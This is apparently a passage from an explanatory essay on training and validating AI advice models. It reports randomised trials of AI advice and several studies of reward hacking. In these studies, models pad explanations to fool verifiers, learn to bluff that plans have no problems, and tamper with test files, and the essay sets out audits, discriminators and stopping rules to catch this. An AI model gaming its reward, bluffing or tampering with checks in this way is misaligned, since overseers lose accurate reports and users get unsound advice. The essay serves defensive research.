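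Shopping is an easy case, because the product table determines whether a purchase is suitable. To rate advice about the four-day week this way, a simulator would have to include what happens to staff in the third year, which nobody knows. The customers who didn't buy anything also learned nothing new before giving their second rating. The same would be true of the charity's director if the charity kept its five-day week.

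### What happened to people who received AI advice

A randomised trial can measure the real consequences of advice without a simulator. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one that the UK AI Security Institute ran with 2,302 participants. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies with it. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The well-being of those who had discussed a personal issue was no better than the control group's.

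An automated grader, trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, screened every message for safety. The researchers reviewed the messages it flagged and judged only 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. The advice didn't improve well-being, though a developer with only the safety score might have concluded that it was good. The well-being measure is also limited, because good career advice may take more than three weeks to make anyone happier.

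People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the control group showed the same difference between people who followed suggestions about their hobbies and people who ignored them. The difference is therefore not good evidence that the advice worked. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to change, or more inclined to report improvement.

An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave half of 640 Kenyan business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the other half a standard business guide. The adviser had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done about 15% better. The evidence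 for the gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss.

The 2024 working paper suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes the difference to which advice owners chose to follow. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers explain that both groups received similar advice, but struggling owners more often acted on generic tips such as cutting prices and buying advertising. More successful owners picked ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner, for example, began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

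Both groups' advice would have scored similarly if judged only on the text. Likewise, the effect of a reply to the charity's director depends on what the director does with it. A list of five options might help an experienced manager but lead a new one to choose the easiest.

Advice can also affect people who never asked for it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long randomised trial in a Chinese hospital, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits, in which some patients had access to a chatbot. Access shifted patients' and doctors' decisions in the direction of the chatbot's advice.

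### Testing a cheaper score against a trial

Nobody can run a trial for every answer in a training run, but one trial can show whether a cheaper score is worth using. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose several versions of a model, including one trained on the cheap score.
2. Randomly assign people who want advice to one of the versions or to a control group.
3. Calculate the cheap score for each reply.
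4. Measure an outcome chosen in advance, such as regret after six months.
5. Check whether the versions with higher average scores also led to better average outcomes.

The last step compares versions rather than individuals, because motivated people may rate advice highly and also do well for reasons unrelated to it. Everyone should also use their version for the same length of time. In a five-day trial with 992 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that repeated use had a larger effect than personalisation on how competent and useful the AI seemed.

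The shopping experiment is a small validation. One of the two chatbots led to much better decisions, but their immediate ratings were almost equal. Ratings given afterwards identified the better one. With only two chatbots, though, a random score would pick the better one half the time, whereas it would put five in the right order only once in 120 attempts.

A validated score may become unreliable once a model trains on it. Liang and colleagues found that customers' immediate ratings correlated with the value of their decisions for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. A developer who had tested immediate ratings only on the first chatbot would have approved a score that fails on the second. Each new version trained on the score therefore needs its own trial.

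Such trials have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, a developer needs about 1,600 people per version, or 8,000 for five versions. For the four-day week, the participants would be employers, and few developers could recruit thousands of them and wait three years. Developers could validate a score on decisions whose results come sooner, but would then have to assume that it also works for decisions whose results come slowly. Someone also has to choose which outcome to measure, and a trial that measures only staff turnover can't show whether the callers were worse off.

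### Showing which part nobody has checked

Until a developer has such evidence, the reply itself should make clear what the checks covered. A label such as "95% of claims verified" at the top would appear to endorse the recommendation as well. It is safer to attach each result to the statement it concerns, as in this invented reply:

> I would try a four-day week for six months from September, with volunteers covering the helpline on the fifth day. This is my judgement, and the evidence doesn't settle it. Staff turnover fell by 57% across the companies in the 2022 British trial. I checked that figure against the trial report, but it doesn't show how many people would have left under a five-day week. You told me that your staff spend six hours a week in meetings they could drop, and I haven't checked this. We don't know whether staff would stay for three years, because the trials were too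 short to show it. If the volunteers can't cover the fifth day, some callers will wait a day longer, and whether that is acceptable is for you to decide. If it isn't, I would keep five days and still cut the meetings.

The recommendation includes the condition that would reverse it, so the director can disagree about the callers without disputing the facts. The lack of long-term evidence has its own line because a list of checked facts alone would hide it.

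A developer can test a draft by reversing its recommendation. If every checked statement would still be true, the reply should make clear that those facts don't decide the matter. The turnover figure, for example, would be just as true in a reply that argued against the change.

A general warning probably won't be enough. Luettgau and colleagues clearly told participants that their advice came from a language model and to treat it with caution, yet three quarters reported following it. They were no less likely to follow high-stakes advice. Every participant received the warning, so the trial can't show whether it had any effect. More specific information may work better. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. This suggests that readers respond to weak reasons when they can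 see them.

A separate program should assign the labels, because a model trained on a fact-check score could avoid a penalty by relabeling a doubtful claim from "checked" to "for you to decide".

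## Detecting and limiting gaming during training

A developer who trains an adviser on any of these scores should expect the training to find the score's mistakes. Five precautions apply whether the score comes from fact-checks, rubrics, forecasts or other models:

1. Attack the score before training, by looking for bad answers that get high marks.
2. Reserve a stronger measure, such as ratings by experts who check the evidence, and never use it in the reward.
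3. Record both at every *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, on questions kept out of training.
4. Read the answers on which the two differ most.
5. Write down in advance what result will stop the run, since stopping is hard to justify while the training score is still rising.

### Attacking the score first

A developer can run an attack without a trained model by writing, for a few dozen questions, a good answer and several that are worse in known ways. Worse replies to the charity's director could leave out the warning about short trials, add a page of labour history, give the wrong turnover figure or recommend a start date without reasons. The *selection error* is the share of pairs of a good and a worse answer in which the worse one scores higher, with ties counting as half. If the worse answer scores higher in 10 of 50 pairs and ties in another 6, the selection error is 13/50, or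 26%.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this number predicts gaming. The researchers used programs that allow or block an AI agent's action, such as emailing login details to a public website, based on ten features, including the user's role (an intern, for example) and the destination. The model had to explain each decision. There were only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features had settled a decision and give every explanation a true score. An explanation scored lower if it left out features that mattered or cited ones that didn't.

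The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps with each of several faulty verifiers, using the exact verifier only to measure the true score, which started at 0.731. Where a table row lists two final scores, they come from two runs.

| What the verifier did | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Scored explanations exactly | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Lacked one of the program's rules | 6.6% | 0.875, 0.840 |
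| Confused related features | 3.6% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Used a language model to find the cited features | 9.0% | 0.865 |
| Misread each feature 5% of the time | 8.0% | 0.821 |
| Misread each feature 15% of the time | 19.2% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misread each feature 30% of the time | 35.1% | 0.641 |
| Checked only the stated decision | 45.3% | 0.714 |
| Checked only for missing features | 19.3% | 0.692 |
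| Checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 20.9% | 0.667, 0.639 |

The model gamed the last two verifiers by citing irrelevant features, which neither verifier penalized. Citing every feature is always enough to settle a decision. In one run with the last verifier, its score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The padded explanations were no longer than the earlier ones, so a developer who watched only length would have missed the problem.

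Verifiers that lacked a rule, confused features or used a language model as the reader did little or no harm. They often gave an explanation the wrong score but usually ranked two explanations correctly, and the training method learns mainly from comparisons within a group of answers. The language-model result comes from a single run.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed in another way. It gave nearly every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. In one later repeat, the verifier's score was still near its maximum at the end, but the true score was about as far below the result of exact training as in a gamed run. A developer should therefore also record how often all the answers to a question get the same score.

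Arunkumar and colleagues tested the last verifier in ten more runs, with different software and sometimes a model from another company. Training with it did worse than exact training every time, but the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the team couldn't explain why it was smaller. Selection error therefore seems useful for spotting a dangerous verifier, but not for predicting how much damage it will do. The experiments also cover only small models and one narrow kind of explanation.

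A handwritten set of attacks covers only the tricks its author thought of. The developer can also sample several hundred answers from the untrained model and read the highest-scoring ones, or rephrase high-scoring answers to see whether they keep their scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which rephrasing removed 43% of the reward a model had gained in training. The developer also needs to repeat the attack as the model improves. One verifier in their survey rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

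### Why wrong acceptances usually cost more

Training makes wrongly accepted answers more common, but wrongly rejecting a good answer does less harm because the model usually has others that pass. In experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, verifiers that scored too high on average did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, when selection error and the share of steps with anything to learn were the same. The repeat runs gave a ratio of 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so only the direction is reasonably secure.

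The argument is weaker for random errors, because a model can't learn to trigger them. If a verifier randomly accepts a share *x* of bad answers and rejects a share *y* of good ones, the average gap in reward between good and bad answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − *x* − *y*. Accepting 30% of bad answers and rejecting 10% of good ones leaves a gap of 0.6, and so does accepting 10% of bad answers and rejecting 30% of good ones. Even so, Gupta and Joshi report a programming experiment in which wrong acceptances did slightly more harm. With a gap of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

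Wrong rejections can be the bigger problem when good answers are rare. If only one of 16 replies warns the director about the short trials, and the verifier rejects it, the model has no accepted example of the warning to learn from. A verifier that always rejects one kind of good answer also teaches the model to avoid it. This can happen when the verifier relies on a web search that can't confirm facts from the charity's own calendars. Experimental results are also mixed. Arunkumar and colleagues cite work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics problems, in which random wrong rejections did more damage than random wrong acceptances.

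Accepting wrong answers during training sometimes does almost no harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which leaky programming tests raised the training score by 8.37 points with practically no effect on separate tests. In an arithmetic experiment, by contrast, accuracy was 85.6% with a clean verifier but only 0.6% with one that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

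A verifier that is too strict is usually better than one that is too lenient, as long as the developer first checks that good answers of every important kind still pass often enough for the model to learn from them.

### What the training record cannot show

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even a complete training record, with every answer, score and update, can't be used to identify wrongly accepted answers without some further knowledge of which answers are correct.

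Suppose a verifier accepts both a reply that promises the director low turnover for three years and a reply that says nobody knows. The first reply could be the right one, or the second could be. The verifier gives the same scores in either case, so the model gets the same updates and training produces the same record. No program that reads only this record can tell which reply is right, however long training lasts. If a change makes wrong answers rarer in one case, it will make right answers rarer in the other.

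The training score can also rise while the model gets worse. Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*). When *p* rises from 70% to 90% and *q* from 30% to 60%, the training score rises 20 points while correctness falls from 49% to 36%.

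The reserved measure therefore has to use information that the verifier lacks. For advice, that information could come from experts who read the trial reports, or from forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

Checks during training also need enough answers to give a precise score. In the study by Arunkumar and colleagues, the final scores came from 96 explanations and had a standard error of about 0.02. The checks during training used eight, which would give a standard error of about 0.06, as large as the fall from 0.731 to 0.667.

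To choose which answers to read, the developer can rank a checkpoint's answers once by the verifier's scores and once by the experts', then sort them by the difference in rank. Answers that did well with the verifier and badly with the experts come first. The developer should also read a few random answers, because a trick that fools both measures doesn't create a difference in rank. Any new trick is added to the set of attacks.

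### Rewards that teach a model to bluff

Some gaming is predictable from the sizes of the rewards. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied tasks where a checker can confirm one kind of answer and another kind earns a reward without a check. For example, a model inspecting a program can report a bug and give an input that triggers it, which is easy to test, or it can call the program correct, which no set of tests can prove.

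Let *b* be the reward for the unchecked answer, *r* the reward for a confirmed fault and *p* the chance that the model's attempt to show a fault succeeds. On a faulty program, bluffing earns *b* and trying to show the fault earns *pr* on average. As a first approximation, training teaches the model to bluff if *pr* is less than *b*.

The director might ask a model to look for problems with the charity's plan. Suppose the model gets a reward of 0.5 for saying "I see no problems", 1 for reporting a problem that the evidence confirms, and 0 for reporting one that it doesn't. If 40% of the model's attempts to find a problem succeed, trying gets an average reward of only 0.4, so training pushes the model towards approving flawed plans. Raising the reward for a confirmed problem to 1.5 raises that average to 0.6, which makes trying better than saying there are no problems.

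The prediction was more reliable for ratios above 1 than for ratios below 1. In seven sets of experiments on logic puzzles, program checking and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which the paper defines as ending with honesty of 20% or less. Some runs slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model's attempts improved before it stopped making them. At a ratio of 0.95 on one logic task, all four runs recovered and ended 68% to 85% honest. For comparison, the team also rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement. In that comparison, all nine matched runs below 1 collapsed.

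Rewarding models too heavily for finding faults causes the opposite problem, where they reject correct work. After training at a reward ratio of 3, two program-checking models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74%. An adviser trained with a similar reward could start inventing problems with sound plans, so the reserved questions should include both sound and flawed plans.

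Bottman and Oblomkov had more success when they started with a favourable reward and later switched to a less favourable one. On a harder logic task, they first improved the model's attempts by rewarding only answers with valid proofs, then switched to the less favourable reward. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67% honest. Models trained on the less favourable reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, then recovered only to between 20% and 47%.

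A bluffing model may still contain information it no longer reports. Before RL, the team trained a probe on the model's internal activations on one logic task. In the models that collapsed, the probe still ranked the two kinds of problem correctly at least 92% of the time, although its original cut-off no longer worked. A developer could try using such a probe as a monitor, but would need questions with known answers.

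### Setting the stopping rule

A run can recover from a dip in the reserved measure. In logic runs just above Bottman and Oblomkov's threshold, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to between 94% and 98%. It fell because the model first learned to say "provable" on the problems where that was right, then carried the habit over to the others. In program checking, honesty fell almost to zero before it began to recover. A rule that stops training at the first bad checkpoint would end such runs too early.

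For the charity's adviser, the developer might have experts rate replies to the same 100 reserved questions every 50 training steps. If the average rating is more than two standard errors below its best value at two checkpoints in a row, the developer stops training and goes back to the best checkpoint. Waiting for a second bad result wastes some computing, but the best checkpoint is already saved. Choosing the best of many checkpoints is a mild form of selection, so the developer should test the chosen model again on new questions.

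Fairly good evidence supports early stopping, including the rubric experiments by Yang, Guo and colleagues. If experts are too expensive to consult every time, developers can use an easily computed signal, such as the self-internalization gap, to help decide when to consult them. But early stopping only limits the loss from over-optimisation, and the model still learns nothing about qualities that the score leaves out.

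### How many answers to audit

Audits can also form part of the reward, to make gaming unprofitable. Suppose an undetected bad reply earns 1, a detected one costs 3 and honest effort earns 0.4 on average, since honest replies sometimes fail. If auditors check a share *a* of the replies, a bad reply earns an average of

(1 − *a*) × 1 − 3*a* = 1 − 4*a*.

This is below 0.4 only when *a* is greater than 0.15, so the auditors must check more than 15% of replies. If a detected bad reply cost 9, they would need to check more than 6%. The calculation assumes that

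- the auditor is always right,
- audits are random, and the model can't predict which replies they will cover,
- every bad reply would otherwise pass the verifier,
- the model learns from average rewards and has tried both kinds of reply often enough for the averages to matter.

The first assumption is the least realistic. An auditor who catches only 60% of bad replies has to check more than 25% of all replies. If the auditor also wrongly penalizes 10% of honest replies, with the same penalty of 3, they have to check about 29%. Those error rates are not especially pessimistic, given that the specialists in the *DeepFact* study missed a quarter to a half of the planted errors.

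The figure also changes if the training algorithm divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. In a group with one bad reply and one honest reply worth exactly 0.4, it then matters only which reward is higher, so a penalty of 3 deters no more than a penalty of 1. Auditors would have to check more than half of the replies.

In a run as large as DeepSeek-R1's, with over five million answers, auditing 15% would mean about 800,000 audits. The auditor would usually have to be a stronger model, with people checking some of its verdicts. Once those verdicts enter the reward, the auditor is part of the proxy, and the developer needs a different measure that is kept out of the reward.

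A much smaller experiment by Moya and colleagues suggests that partial audits can work. A model with 0.5 billion parameters had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair, and every prompt contained a hint in which only that pair was correct. Without audits, the share of answers that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The team then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to train the model away from errors the verifier had accepted. The share of correct answers reached 95.2%, with an average of 72 audits per run. When the team audited every accepted answer, it reached 97.2%.

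The method also adjusts each correction so that it doesn't slow the rise in accepted answers. This sped up early progress but didn't improve the final result. Without the adjustment, the method reached 96.1% with a quarter of the audits. The theory behind the method assumes that audits are always right and that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and both were true in the experiment. The model had already learned from correct solutions, so it had good answers to return to. All three conditions would be harder to meet for advice about the four-day week.

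### Drift penalties and demonstrations

The most common safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. Moya and colleagues point out that this limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. If the divergence is *K*, the share of accepted errors can differ from the original model's by at most √(*K*/2). At *K* = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points either way. Choosing the best of 16 answers can produce a divergence of about 1.8, which raises the limit to 96 points, so it guarantees almost nothing.

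A stronger penalty stopped the fact-checked models of Chen, Asai and colleagues from shifting to short, uninformative answers. But *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty did not prevent cheating when a 3-billion-parameter model was given number puzzles to solve in code and could tamper with the file that tested its solutions. After ordinary RL, the model cheated on more than 96% of the puzzles, whether it was trained with no penalty, a weak one or one ten times stronger. A cheating answer can share most of its wording with an honest one, so the penalty for it may be small.

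Damani and colleagues did much better with demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. A second model, the *discriminator*, learns throughout training to tell the demonstrations from the trained model's answers. The reward is the verifier's mark multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. Cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. Cheating increased around step 30, then fell to almost nothing. The team thinks the discriminator learned to recognise it once it became common.

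Multiplying the two marks matters because a cheating answer can pass the verifier. If the discriminator gives that answer 0.05, it earns 0.05 when the marks are multiplied and 1.05 when they are added. Adding the marks worked clearly worse in the puzzle experiment but made little difference in a bug-fixing experiment, where small edits looked more human and could also be correct.

For the charity's adviser, the demonstrations could be replies by experienced consultants. They would show how cautiously to discuss the third year and how much detail a director needs, so nobody would have to write criteria for either. But the discriminator might not detect a wrong turnover figure in a reply that otherwise sounds like a consultant's, so a verifier would still need to check the facts.

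The method also needs a lot of training data. The puzzle experiment had 15,000 training examples, and an OpenAI model wrote the demonstrations. The discriminator can rely on superficial features. In another experiment, it read whole stories and relied heavily on their length, and training was unstable until the team gave it summaries instead. Damani and colleagues caution that their method won't always prevent gaming.

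### Combining and changing verifiers

Using several scores helps only if they make different mistakes. If two verifiers each accept 10% of bad answers, both will accept only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if their mistakes are the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading model judges are worth about two independent votes. By the formula used earlier for forecasters, this implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes.

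Even if two verifiers make independent mistakes at the start, training can still find the 1% of bad answers that fool both, so those answers may not stay rare. The developer should look for scores that no single trick can raise together. In the study by Arunkumar and colleagues, the model gamed two verifiers that both ignored irrelevant features, so combining them would still have rewarded padding. A penalty for irrelevant features addresses padding directly, much as the relevance term does in factuality rewards.

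For the director's question, a fact-check and a rubric could both give high marks to a reply full of true but useless statements. A fact-check and a later measure of how the decision turned out are less likely to fail on the same reply. However, requiring a reply to pass two verifiers means rejecting more good replies. If each verifier independently rejects 10% of good replies, together they reject 19%.

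Changing the verifier during training can stop a trick from earning reward. The discriminator is the most encouraging example. Dropping or adding rubric criteria brought smaller gains. Rotating between model judges that share most of their mistakes would probably achieve less. Training scores from before and after any such change are not comparable, so the developer has to judge progress by the reserved measure.
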